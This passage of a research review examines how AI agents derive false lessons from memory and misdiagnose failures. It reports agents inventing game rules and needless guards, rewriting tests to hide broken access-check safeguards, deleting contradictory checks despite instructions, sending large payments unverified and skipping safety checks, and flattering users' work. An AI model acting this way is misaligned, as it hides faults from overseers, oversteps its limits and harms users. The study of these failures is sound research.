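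The logs came from a simple game on a four-by-four board. Each log covered twelve games of four moves each, and a tag on every move showed whether it was legal. The model could switch on any of four guards. One repaired malformed moves, one added notes to the agent's view of the board, one blocked moves off the board, and one blocked any "special-rule violation". The last guard reacted only to illegal castling (a chess move), which the program that generated the games could not produce. If a model switched this guard on for an ordinary log, Wang and colleagues could be certain that the log contained no violation for it to block.

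Five models each examined every kind of log 12 times:

| What the log contained | Runs in which the model added the special-rule guard |
|---|---|
| Only legal moves, with no pattern | 0 of 60 |
| Only legal moves, with a repeated square in three to five games | 15 of 60 |
| Some illegal castling moves, which the researchers had inserted | 60 of 60 |

The models could therefore recognize a real violation, and they left the guard off when the log had no pattern. They still chose the guard for every real violation after Wang and colleagues removed the words "special" and "castle" from everything the models read, so they weren't just matching those words.

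The middle row shows the 15 runs with invented failures. In one game, the agent played C3 once and then B2 three times, and the log tagged all four moves as legal. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote that repeats like these broke "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice", but the game has no such rule.

### Three conditions for inventing a rule

Wang and colleagues found that a model invented a violation in a single proposal only when three conditions held at once. One was that the pattern resembled a familiar rule. When the researchers planted repeated squares in exactly four games, models added the guard in 13 of 60 runs. They also planted three patterns that match no common game rule (moves in one column, along a diagonal and to the corners), and models added the guard in none of those 180 runs. Many board games forbid playing on an occupied square or limit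 repetition, so the models probably took the rule from what they already knew about games.

The 15 cases also depended on instructions that left open the possibility of an unstated rule. Adding a short note saying that the legality tags covered every rule of the game reduced them to zero. GLM-5.1 still noticed the repeated squares, but in some runs it proposed showing the agent where it had already played so that it wouldn't waste moves.

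The remaining condition was a prompt worded as if there were failures to fix. The original prompt described the logs as "failing games" and requested guards to remove the failures. With a neutral prompt, which described them as "logged games" and requested whatever guards the episodes warranted, the count again fell from 15 to zero.

This assumption is the closest link to lesson writing, because ReasoningBank's instruction for failures also assumes there was a fault. The original prompt already allowed the model to choose no guards and told it to remove any that were unwarranted, but in some runs the claim that the games had failed outweighed this permission. The tasks differ, so this is only weak evidence that Nakayashiki's single instruction worked partly by no longer requiring an explanation. Users can also make false claims of failure, and *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes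 agents that damaged correct work after someone wrongly told them it was faulty.

GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15 invented violations in only 12 runs. Qwen3.7 Max produced three, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced one, and the other two models produced none. The overall rate of 25% for these five models therefore describes most of them poorly. Three models tested later produced two more invented violations in 36 runs, both from Qwen3.6 Flash.

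The concentration also weakens the evidence for the three conditions. GLM-5.1's drop from 11 invented violations in 12 runs to none is very unlikely to be chance, but Qwen3.7 Max's drop from three to none could easily be. The conditions are therefore well supported for GLM-5.1 but only plausible for the other models.

The unnecessary guard did no harm in this game because it blocked only castling. But if GLM-5.1's reason for adding it were written down as a lesson, an agent that believed the lesson would give up legal moves, thinking it could never play the same square twice.

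### Why the invented guard stays

Wang and colleagues then put the models in a loop. In each of four rounds, a model could propose guards to add, and a program accepted the proposal if it did not lower the score. For a set of guards $H$, the score was

$$S(H) = \frac{\text{games with no failure when the guards in } H \text{ are running}}{\text{all games}}$$

If every move is legal, the score is 12/12 whatever guards are running. Adding a useless guard leaves it at 12/12, so the program accepts the guard. Removing the guard wouldn't change the score either, and this loop had no step for removing guards anyway. The invented guard was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round, 8 after the second, 10 after the third and 11 after the fourth.

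These results were surprising because the loop's prompt did not mention failing games and displayed the perfect score, and a neutral prompt had been enough to prevent the error in single proposals. Wang and colleagues think the task of repeatedly adding guards itself put pressure on the models. GLM-5.1 added the guard in 5 of its 12 runs, down from 11, while DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had never added it in a single proposal, also added it in 5 of 12. Removing the assumption of failure from a prompt helps, but a model may still invent failures when its job is to keep improving something.

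A program that accepts only improvements would reject the useless guard if a model proposed it alone. But on logs with some real failures, a model can propose it together with guards that work, and the improvement from those gets the whole set accepted. This happened in 2 of 60 runs. In another version, the model had to cite, for each guard, a game in which that guard would have removed a real failure, and code checked the citation. The program then accepted the two useful guards in all 60 runs and never accepted the useless one, but this relied on code that could identify every real failure.

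Letting models remove guards could also help. In a related experiment, models that took a second look at a set of guards dropped a useless one 88% of the time. But when Wang and colleagues gave them a false record in which a useful guard had achieved nothing, they deleted that guard 96% of the time, following the record without checking whether it was right.

### A correct repair in the wrong place

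*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) examined procedures that were right when the agent learned them, unlike the rule about repeated squares, which was false from the start. An agent first completed ordinary work and wrote a note about it. A fresh session of the same model then received the note and a task it didn't suit. For comparison, other sessions received either no memory or the raw transcript of the earlier work. The experiments covered five Claude models and GPT-5.6.

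One experiment used software tests, small programs that check whether other code works correctly. In the learning sessions, a library function had been changed on purpose, but its test still expected the old result. The agent could not edit the function, and the correct repair was to update the test. After ten such sessions, a typical note was an instruction to treat the read-only code as correct and change the test.

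Liang and colleagues then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the code was wrong and the test was right. Each function was a safeguard, such as an access check or a rule for how long to keep records, and the agent still could not edit the function. The proper response was to leave the failing test alone and report the problem. The researchers counted how often the agent instead changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault.

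In one case, according to the documentation, users with an unknown role had no permissions, but the code gave them administrator rights, including the right to delete. With its note, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that this looked like a security bug but still rewrote the test to expect that an unknown role could delete. Without the note, it left the test alone and reported the bug. Across the five Claude models, agents with notes hid this fault in 33 of 60 sessions, while agents without memory hid it in none of 15.

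The table shows the results for all 50 cases and for an experiment on everyday tasks in which the agent should have checked with the user before acting.

| Model | Hid the fault: no memory | Hid the fault: transcript | Hid the fault: own note | Acted without asking: no memory | Acted without asking: transcript | Acted without asking: own note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 45% | 78% | 0% | 34% | 79% |
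| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 1% | 82% | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 9% | 77% | 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5% | 1% | 41% | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |

GPT-5.6 hid the fault in 96% of sessions with a note and 36% without one. The low figures for Claude Fable 5 are harder to interpret because, among its test-repair sessions, a safety filter ended 39% of those with notes and 91% of those with transcripts. Liang and colleagues counted these sessions as not hiding the fault. When they are excluded, the model still hid the fault in only about 9% of sessions with a note.

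Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 hid more than half of the faults after only one learning session. More sessions did not always lead to more hidden faults. Claude Opus 4.8 hid 8% of them after five sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen. Each of these figures comes from only six notes, so a few unusual notes could explain the swings.

ImpossibleBench is a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, and agents were explicitly told not to modify the tests. Notes from the same kind of repair work raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. Part of the increase came from agents finishing more runs, since Liang and colleagues counted runs that reached the message limit as not cheating. Among finished runs, the rate rose from 60% to 95%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 pointed to the ten similar repairs in its notes, dismissed the instruction as boilerplate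 and deleted the contradictory check.

### Errors in writing and errors in reading

An agent can apply a procedure too widely because its note is too broad or because it stretches a narrow note. Liang and colleagues describe the difference using sets of situations. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the earlier work $H$ justifies the procedure, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the situations that the memory $m$ covers as worded. If the agent applies the procedure in a situation $x$ outside $\mathrm{sc}(H)$, there are two possibilities:

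$$\underbrace{x \in \mathrm{sc}(m)}_{\text{the memory is too broad}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \underbrace{x \notin \mathrm{sc}(m)}_{\text{the agent stretches the memory}}$$

The rule "When a test disagrees with the code, update the test" is broader than "Update this test, because the library changed on purpose," which covers only cases like the original. The broader rule also applies when a test fails because a safeguard is broken. A transcript records the work itself, so it can't be broader than the work, and any harm it causes must come from how the agent reads it.

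By that measure, the models in the test-repair experiment overgeneralized mostly while writing their notes. All five Claude models hid faults more often with their own notes than without memory, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did so with a transcript, so it overgeneralized while reading as well.

The gap between notes and transcripts only roughly measures the harm from writing notes. A note is shorter and reads more like an order, which could make an agent follow it more readily even if it covered no more situations than the transcript. An agent can also apply a note that is already too broad to situations the note doesn't cover.

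The experiment on asking permission had more mixed results. Agents did minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and the user told them to stop asking for confirmation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". In a later session with this note, the agent sent about $1.2 million in payments to an unverified account in all ten attempts. Without the note, it questioned the account every time.

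Some of these users had asked for something broad. "You don't need to keep asking me" could reasonably apply to later sessions, though not to a payment of that size. But in another 100 scenarios, no user was available, and to act safely the agent only had to run an optional check before doing something irreversible. The earlier request included no instruction to skip such checks, yet notes raised the rate of unsafe actions from below 1% to at least 66% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and at least 35% for Claude Opus 4.7.

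Claude Opus 4.8 acted without asking about as often with a transcript as with a note. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to apply a batch of decisions that someone had supposedly reviewed, one of which was harmful, it acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either a transcript or a note. Liang and colleagues could not explain why batches had this effect.

Given these results, better wording alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. A model judge rated 93% of 599 permission notes as broader than the user's instruction, but even notes rated fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models, but its unsafe actions also increased. By contrast, Tang, Gao and colleagues found in *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) that broad lessons did more harm outside their proper scope than specific ones, and that narrowing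 some of the harmful lessons repaired them. Narrower wording is probably worthwhile, but developers would still need to test how agents behave with it.

### Kindness, strictness and invented flaws

Liang and colleagues also studied notes about how to give feedback. Some users had described a painful event and asked for kindness, while others had suffered because someone missed their errors and wanted stricter criticism. The agents then judged unrelated work supposedly written by the same user.

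Notes about kindness made the agents judge work too generously. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55% of comparisons, up from 21% without memory. With one such note, Claude Opus 4.7 approved a calculation that reduced 66/1326 to 12/221 instead of 11/221.

Notes about strictness led the agents to report errors that did not exist. Claude Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. As in the board game, the model had reason to expect a fault and reported one in correct material, but here the expectation came from its own note rather than the prompt. These notes recorded what a user wanted, not what caused an outcome, so they are less direct evidence about superstitious lessons than the test-repair notes.

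### Correct solutions, wrong lessons

A model can also write false lessons from examples that contain no mistakes. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles that it had solved without memory. Each puzzle required it to work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. After each puzzle, the model saw a correct solution and updated its stored lessons. After ten passes through the set, it solved about 53% of the puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

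The drop from 100% may overstate the damage, because a model that solves a puzzle once does not always solve it again. Zhang and colleagues also ran each of 33 puzzles ten times. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved every puzzle at least once, but its average success rate was 58.5%. With lessons from ten passes, the average was 38.5%. This loss of 20 percentage points is smaller, but it is measured against a proper baseline.

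After one run of ten passes through 19 puzzles, the model's memory had shrunk to a single rule: treat the largest shape as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the shapes inside. This rule suited some of the puzzles. GPT-5.4 then applied it to a new puzzle that only required erasing one color and got all ten test grids wrong, though it got them all right without memory.

Zhang's web summary, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, gives a simpler example from a text game about science experiments. One lesson was that a lighter, fire or oven may be necessary to change the state of a substance. That is true of melting and boiling, but it is incomplete because freezing requires cooling.

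### What artificial tasks leave open

An agent can therefore learn a false lesson without bad luck or a real failure. It is still unknown how often agents write and follow such lessons in ordinary use, because the researchers designed these tasks to expose the errors. Liang and colleagues, for example, chose later tasks to which the notes did not apply. An agent that regularly repairs outdated tests may seldom encounter a broken safeguard, and its note could save time in all other cases.

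As in Nakayashiki's experiment, the agents received their notes without searching for them. When the task is a payment, a search might leave out a note about deleting files, but it can also retrieve a harmful one. *Remembering More, Risking More* describes a developer's assistant that wrote a workflow note during routine work, retrieved it in a later session and exposed login credentials by following it.

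Invented failures may be hard to identify outside a game with known rules, because few real tasks come with a complete list of what can go wrong. Wang and colleagues tried a version in which models chose defenses against malicious instructions hidden in text. At first, models seemed to add needless defenses in 59 of 60 runs, but some of the supposedly harmless text contained attacks. After the researchers corrected this and other flaws, models added defenses in 12 of 60 runs when harmless text contained security words and in 9 of 60 when it did not, a difference that could easily be chance. Even a defense against an attack that has not happened yet may be a sensible precaution.

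None of these experiments shows how long a false lesson would last if the agent could revise it after seeing the consequences. In the test-repair case, the lesson might persist, because an agent that rewrites a correct test sees it pass, and an evaluator that checks only the test result would record a success. The agent could then count each hidden fault as further evidence for its note. Liang and colleagues did not test this, because they did not let agents update their notes in the later sessions.

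## Logs of agents that blamed the wrong cause

The experiments described so far produced false lessons on purpose, but old logs can show whether agents also write them when nobody is trying to cause them. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) reanalyzed public logs of Reflexion, in which an agent writes a reflection after each failed attempt and then retries. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, had up to 15 attempts at each of 134 household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. It solved 84 on the first attempt and wrote at least one reflection on each of the other 50.

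On 16 of those 50 tasks, the agent kept writing nearly the same reflection. None of the 121 reflections on these tasks named the task's object. In one case, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave. Dixit and colleagues report that every attempt nevertheless began with the correct task. They call the problem memory confabulation, after the psychological term for mistaking something one has made up for something one has observed.

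In three of the tasks, the agent had both the object and its destination wrong. In three others, it had the right destination but the wrong object. On a task to examine a mug under a desk lamp, it spent its first three attempts following a search route that suited a different room.

### Measuring repetition

Dixit and colleagues define a Reflection Repetition Rate. If the memory $M$ for one task holds the reflections $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_n$, then

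$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{|\{r_i : i \ge 1,\ \exists\, j < i,\ \mathrm{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85\}|}{|M| - 1}$$

The function sim compares the characters of two texts and equals 1 when they are identical. The rate is the share of reflections, excluding the first, that nearly copy an earlier one. If an agent writes five reflections and three of the last four are near copies, the rate is 0.75. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" when the rate is at least 0.5.

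Tasks with a higher rate took more attempts (a rank correlation of 0.81). The 16 frozen tasks took 7.6 trials on average and the other 34 took 1.5. These figures must count only failed attempts, because the agent failed each task at least once. Part of the correlation is built in, because an agent that succeeds after one reflection has had no chance to repeat itself. The average of 1.5 means that this happened in at least roughly half of the 34 tasks.

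A high rate doesn't show that the reflections were false either, because an agent that diagnoses a problem correctly but can't carry out the solution may write the same diagnosis every time.

### What the missing objects show

The evidence that the reflections were false is that they did not name the right object, which is only a proxy for a wrong diagnosis. A reflection such as "I should have opened the drawers before searching the shelves" could be right without mentioning a mug. A reflection can also name the right object and be wrong, as Dixit and colleagues acknowledge. The desk-lamp reflection that Shinn and colleagues published with Reflexion was about the right objects but blamed the order in which the agent had looked for them.

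Reflections about a tomato are much stronger evidence than reflections that only leave out the mug, but Dixit and colleagues do not say how many of the 121 named a wrong object. It is also surprising that none named the correct object, since the agent rereads the task before every attempt. Dixit and colleagues took the correct object from the name of each task's file. If the files and logs were mismatched, the tomato reflections might belong to a task about a tomato. Comparing each file name with the task description in its log would rule this out, but they do not report doing this.

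### Did the reflections cause the failures?

To test whether memory did harm, Dixit and colleagues reran GPT-3.5 on the 16 tasks, wiping its memory before each of up to ten trials. It solved two tasks on the first trial each, compared with seven and eight trials in the old logs. It never solved the other 14. The researchers conclude that false memories held the agent back on the two tasks and that the rest were too hard for it with or without memory.

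The first conclusion is plausible but rests on two tasks. The old logs also began with an attempt made without reflections, and that attempt failed on both tasks, so luck could explain part of the difference. A change of model could also explain part of it, since OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times and the paper doesn't identify the version used in either set of runs.

The second conclusion conflicts with the paper's own figures. A table lists the number of trials the agent needed for each of the 16 tasks in the old logs, and these add up to 121, the same as the number of reflections. An agent in this loop writes one reflection per failure and stops when it succeeds, so the figures suggest that it solved 12 of the 16 tasks within ten attempts, although the table's bottom line gives zero. Ten of those 12 are among the 14 tasks it couldn't solve without memory. Either the supposedly false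 memories helped, or the old and new runs are not comparable. Either way, the reruns don't show that the 14 tasks were beyond the agent.

### Taking the failed steps from the log

As a remedy, Dixit and colleagues used a program to find the agent's failures instead of asking the agent to work out what had gone wrong. The program searched the log for actions that got the response "Nothing happens" and for identical actions repeated in a loop. It added these to the reflection prompt, together with the task description. The model then had to explain each failure and write a new plan.

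With this prompt, 134 of 156 reflections (86%) named the right object, and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. But the prompt included the task and an instruction to name the exact objects, so the rise in correct mentions is little evidence that the diagnoses improved. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, including the two it had solved without memory. The third, the mug and desk lamp task, took four trials. One extra task in a single set of runs is weak evidence that the remedy works.

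A simpler remedy required the model to quote the failed step, state its cause and give a new plan. With this remedy, the agent solved only the two tasks that it also solved without memory.

Dixit and colleagues also ran the ordinary Reflexion loop with GPT-4o mini, a newer model. It named the right object in all 142 of its reflections, yet it too solved only two tasks, and its repetition rate was still 0.53. On one task, it wrote its reflections as numbered plans and then entered the planning text as commands in the game. The game returned "Nothing happens" at every step for nine attempts in a row.

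They tried a similar remedy on four Python problems from HumanEval on which GPT-3.5 had also repeated itself. The program extracted the failing test and the type of error. The agent solved two of the four problems before the change and two after it, but not the same two. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent now solved two problems on the first attempt, so it wrote no reflections on them. On the other two, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

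### How often models find the faulty step

A better test of diagnosis is to give a model the log of a failure whose cause is already known. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The model has to name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred.

For a run $\tau$, let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run that would have followed if agent $i$ had acted correctly at step $t$. The error is decisive if

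$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If a run has several such errors, the earliest counts as the cause. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours reading the logs to find these errors. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers at first and settled those by discussion.

OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases with one prompting method, and the responsible step in 14.2% with another. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy was close to zero.

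Models have improved a lot since then. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the benchmark's 126 short logs, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested others on short and long logs. *FALAT* (2026) describes a specialized method that traces how one step's output feeds into later steps. The table shows how often each found the exact step.

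| Model or method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, best result from three ways of prompting | 26% | 9% |
| FALAT | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, repeated runs | 45–50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |

The long-log figures for the last two models are rough, since 39% appears to be 11 of 28 logs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another specialized method, which reached 50.0% overall by filtering the log before a model judged it. So the best systems of 2026 still miss the labeled step about half the time, and more often in long runs.

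Models may also hold more information about the error than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier to find the faulty step from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the log. With a small Qwen model, the classifier found the faulty step in 48% of the short logs, compared with 14% for the best prompt. But the classifier was trained on labeled logs, so it may have learned patterns in how the logs were labeled as well as information about the error.

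Longer runs are harder for people to diagnose too. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. In one, a travel-planning agent mistook the nightly price of its lodging for the price of two nights, and later corrected a different budget error but not the lodging total. The best method found the exact step that caused the failure in 24.1% of the runs. Two human annotators judging the same run independently chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Some of the model answers marked wrong may therefore be reasonable readings of the log.

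High scores can also be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined a successor to Who&When in which researchers inserted one error into each run. On its household tasks, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's o3 found the error 56% to 59% of the time. A word-counting classifier found it every time, even though it looked at each step in isolation and could not check whether a step contradicted an earlier one. It succeeded because the inserted errors had a recognizable style.

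Many failures also have no single faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failures by customer-service agents. Only 66 (11.1%) had a confirmed action after which success was no longer possible. In most of the others, the agent gave up too early. An agent that blames one action for such a failure is probably drawing the wrong lesson.

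### Testing a diagnosis by rerunning the task

A finished log can't always show what caused a failure, so *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) calls for restoring the run to an earlier point and continuing it with only the suspected cause changed.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this with 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop. Each of 13 models read a failed run and proposed one replacement action $a'$ at a step $t$ of its choice. A program restored the state before that step, carried out the replacement and let the original agent continue, five times over. It did the same with the agent's original action $a_t$. If $Y_j$ is 1 when continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is

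$$\hat{\rho}(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

The second term is a baseline, which most written reflections lack. When the program restarted runs from a random step without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. If this baseline were not subtracted, a worthless diagnosis would appear to fix more than a quarter of failures.

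Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lowest, at 32.3, although the differences between models could be due to chance. In one run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries but sent them an incomplete email. Seven models replaced the email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded in three of five with the original refund. Following a lesson based on that diagnosis would have meant replacing a sound action with a harmful one.

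Canale and Soulis kept only failures that tended to recur, so their agents did not have to tell these from chance mistakes, as agents must in practice. They had the agents retry 124 failed tasks twice and counted a failure as systematic if the agent failed at least one retry, which left 78. In most or all of the other 46, the same agent succeeded both times without any lesson. The environment was deterministic, so the difference came from randomness in the agent's choices. An agent that wrote a lesson after each of those 46 failures would often have been explaining a mistake it was unlikely to repeat.

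A model can also find the step where a run failed and still misjudge the cause. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a run contained a failure, where it was and what kind of mistake caused it. GPT-4.1 was right about whether there was a failure in 94% of runs, but even when told where the failure was, it picked the right kind of mistake only 56% of the time. Fewer than 30% of runs got correct answers to all three questions. Only fully correct diagnoses were strongly associated with avoiding the same failure later, so a partly correct one may help little. This is a correlation, though, and some mistakes may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid.

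### Explaining one's own failures and someone else's

People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's failures on character or ability, a pattern psychologists call actor-observer asymmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for it in language models in *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment*. They had GPT-5.1 write 200 logs of failures with no clear cause, such as a timeout that could have come from a slow server or a badly chosen setting. Six models judged each log twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer, and each time had to blame either the agent or something outside it.

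In the 100 logs where one agent planned and another carried out the plan, switching a model between the roles of actor and reviewer changed its verdict in 26% to 39% of cases, depending on the model. Some verdicts would change at random whenever a model answers twice, but random changes would go equally often in both directions. In 23 logs, GPT-5.1 blamed outside causes when it was the actor and the agent when it was the reviewer. It did the opposite in only three. The other models' verdicts also changed more often in the first direction.

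In the other 100 logs, an agent worked for a human user. GPT-5.1 changed its verdict in only six of these and blamed the agent in both roles in the other 94. Its verdicts were consistent, but it may have been too ready to blame the agent.

The correct diagnoses for these logs aren't known, so we can't use them to tell which role gives better diagnoses. Li and colleagues added two tests with known causes, in which a program retrieved evidence and a model used it to answer a question. There were three possible diagnoses: necessary evidence was missing, so the cause lay outside the model; the evidence was sufficient but the answer was wrong, so the model was at fault; or the answer was correct. When prompted to take one role or the other, the open model QwQ-32B chose the right diagnosis 54.9% of the time for financial questions and 34.8% for database queries. A small model trained to argue both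 sides before deciding reached 71.2% and 61.4%, but its verdict still changed with its role in 12% and 22% of cases.

The wording of a lesson-writing prompt might therefore affect what the model blames. Reflexion-style prompts include the words "you were unsuccessful", which put the model in the role of the actor. ReasoningBank's prompt refers to "an agent", which puts the model closer to the role of a reviewer. After an actor mistypes an address, it might be more likely to write that the mail server rejects spreadsheets, while a reviewer might be more likely to blame a good export tool after a network fault. Li and colleagues did not ask models to write lessons, so this is only a prediction.

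### Does detailed feedback prevent misattribution?

Dixit and colleagues attribute the false reflections to binary feedback, which leaves the agent to make up a plausible story about what went wrong. Feedback that identifies the failed step should then prevent the error. They support this hypothesis with Reflexion logs from four kinds of task:

| Task | Feedback | "Frozen" cases | Figure given as average repetition rate |
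|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Pass or fail | 16 of 50 (32%) | 0.64 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | Pass or fail | 55 of 67 (82%) | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA (questions about Wikipedia) | Pass or fail | 46 of 100 (46%) | 0.059 |
| HumanEval (programming) | Test results | 4 of 23 (17%) | 0.59 |

The last column seems to mix two measures. Dixit and colleagues explain the 0.059 for HotpotQA as the share of wrong answers that the agent corrected on its next attempt. They compare it with "64% for ALFWorld and 83% for WebShop" as if those were also correction rates, but they are repetition rates, where higher is worse. The HotpotQA row also uses "frozen" differently, to mean questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven attempts.

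Without that row, the comparison is 17% for programming against 32% and 82% for the other tasks. With so few programming problems, the gap between 17% and 32% could easily be chance. The gap between programming and shopping, at 82%, is too large to be chance, but the two tasks differ in many ways besides the feedback.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) provides a fairer test because it kept the task the same and changed only the feedback. A language model wrote and revised the reward function used to train a small agent in grid puzzles. When the model received a detailed diagnosis of what had gone wrong, the trained agents succeeded 97.6% of the time on the harder version of a key-and-door puzzle, compared with 68.6% when it received only numbers such as the success rate. This supports the hypothesis, but the detailed feedback also included a fixed list of common mistakes to avoid, and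 the experiment could not separate the effect of the list from that of diagnosing each attempt.

Other results suggest that the benefit depends on the model. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five independent attempts at a task with up to five successive attempts with feedback after each failure. On a harder version of HumanEval, the best and worst models were 10.8 percentage points apart without feedback and 51.7 points apart when they received details of the failed tests. But on a set of complex instructions, detailed feedback reduced the gap from 33.3 points to 6.7. Some models resubmitted the same answer despite the feedback, and others fixed everything it mentioned but broke something that had worked before. A model can misunderstand a failure and still succeed on the next attempt, so these scores don't measure whether it identified the right cause.

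Agents can misread detailed feedback even when they only have to judge whether they succeeded. *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) describes agents that judged their own answers after seeing concrete results, such as error messages or the output of their code. In tasks with several turns, they called correct answers wrong at rates above 44%. An agent that makes this mistake may then write a lesson about a failure that never happened. Detailed feedback can also be wrong, as when Reflexion's agent wrote faulty tests that rejected correct programs.

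The value of detailed feedback also depends on what the agent needs to know. A failing test can show which input gave the wrong result, which rules out many explanations. In ALFWorld, the message "Nothing happens" shows that an action failed, but not whether the agent was in the wrong place, wasn't holding the object or had mistyped the command. Even specific error messages did not prevent harmful lessons in Nakayashiki's experiment.

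## Audits of memory stores built over many tasks

The agents in the Reflexion logs discarded their reflections after each task, so a false diagnosis could affect only the task it came from. An agent with a memory store can keep using a false diagnosis for hundreds of tasks. To find out how often this happens, researchers have read stored entries and traced them to their source, deleted entries and rerun later tasks, and compared agents' judgments of their own work with the correct ones.

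### Gains that depend on the order of the tasks

Ye and colleagues, who found the lessons about unusable APIs, examined two ways of building a memory, ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory. The latter turns successful runs into short procedures and shows the agent all of them before every task. GPT-5 mini acted as the agent and wrote the memories. It worked through 812 tasks in WebArena, 910 in VisualWebArena, where the agent also has to interpret images, and 267 in SCUBA, a benchmark set in customer-management software. Before writing a memory of each task, it received the benchmark's result, so it did not have to guess whether the attempt had succeeded.

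The researchers ran each experiment three times. Across the benchmarks' 12 domains, they made 24 comparisons between a memory method and the same agent without memory. The standard deviation of the success rate across runs was higher with memory in 17 of the 24. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, for example, the best and worst runs were 4.4 percentage points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank.

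We would expect this if chance events early in a run enter the memory and influence everything after them. The evidence is not strong, though. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, and the effect was weaker with two other models, where ReasoningBank increased the spread in 7 of 12 comparisons for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A wider spread also doesn't show that any lesson was false, because a run that happens to find a useful lesson early will do better than one that finds it late.

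Task order had a clearer effect. The default order tends to put easier tasks first. In two of the three task sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the success rate without memory started at around 75% and later fell below 40%. They shuffled the tasks in two different ways and ran the experiments again:

| Benchmark and method | No memory | Default order | First shuffled order | Second shuffled order |
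|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8% | 56.3% | 49.8% | 50.7% |
| WebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.8% | 54.1% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9% | 55.6% | 56.0% | 56.4% |
| VisualWebArena, Agent Workflow Memory | 54.9% | 54.5% | 52.4% | 52.9% |

When the WebArena tasks were shuffled, ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points became an average loss of 4.5. The gain may have been due to chance (p = 0.23 with three runs, and 0.07 with six). The loss is harder to attribute to chance, but it isn't universal. ReasoningBank did slightly better on VisualWebArena when the tasks were shuffled, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro its shuffled WebArena score was only a point below the score without memory.

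One possible explanation is that starting with easy tasks fills the store with lessons from successes the agent can repeat, while a shuffled order makes the agent explain difficult failures before it knows the websites. Ye and colleagues did not test this, but they read a sample of the stored memories and found several with instructive errors.

### How a distance estimate became a rule

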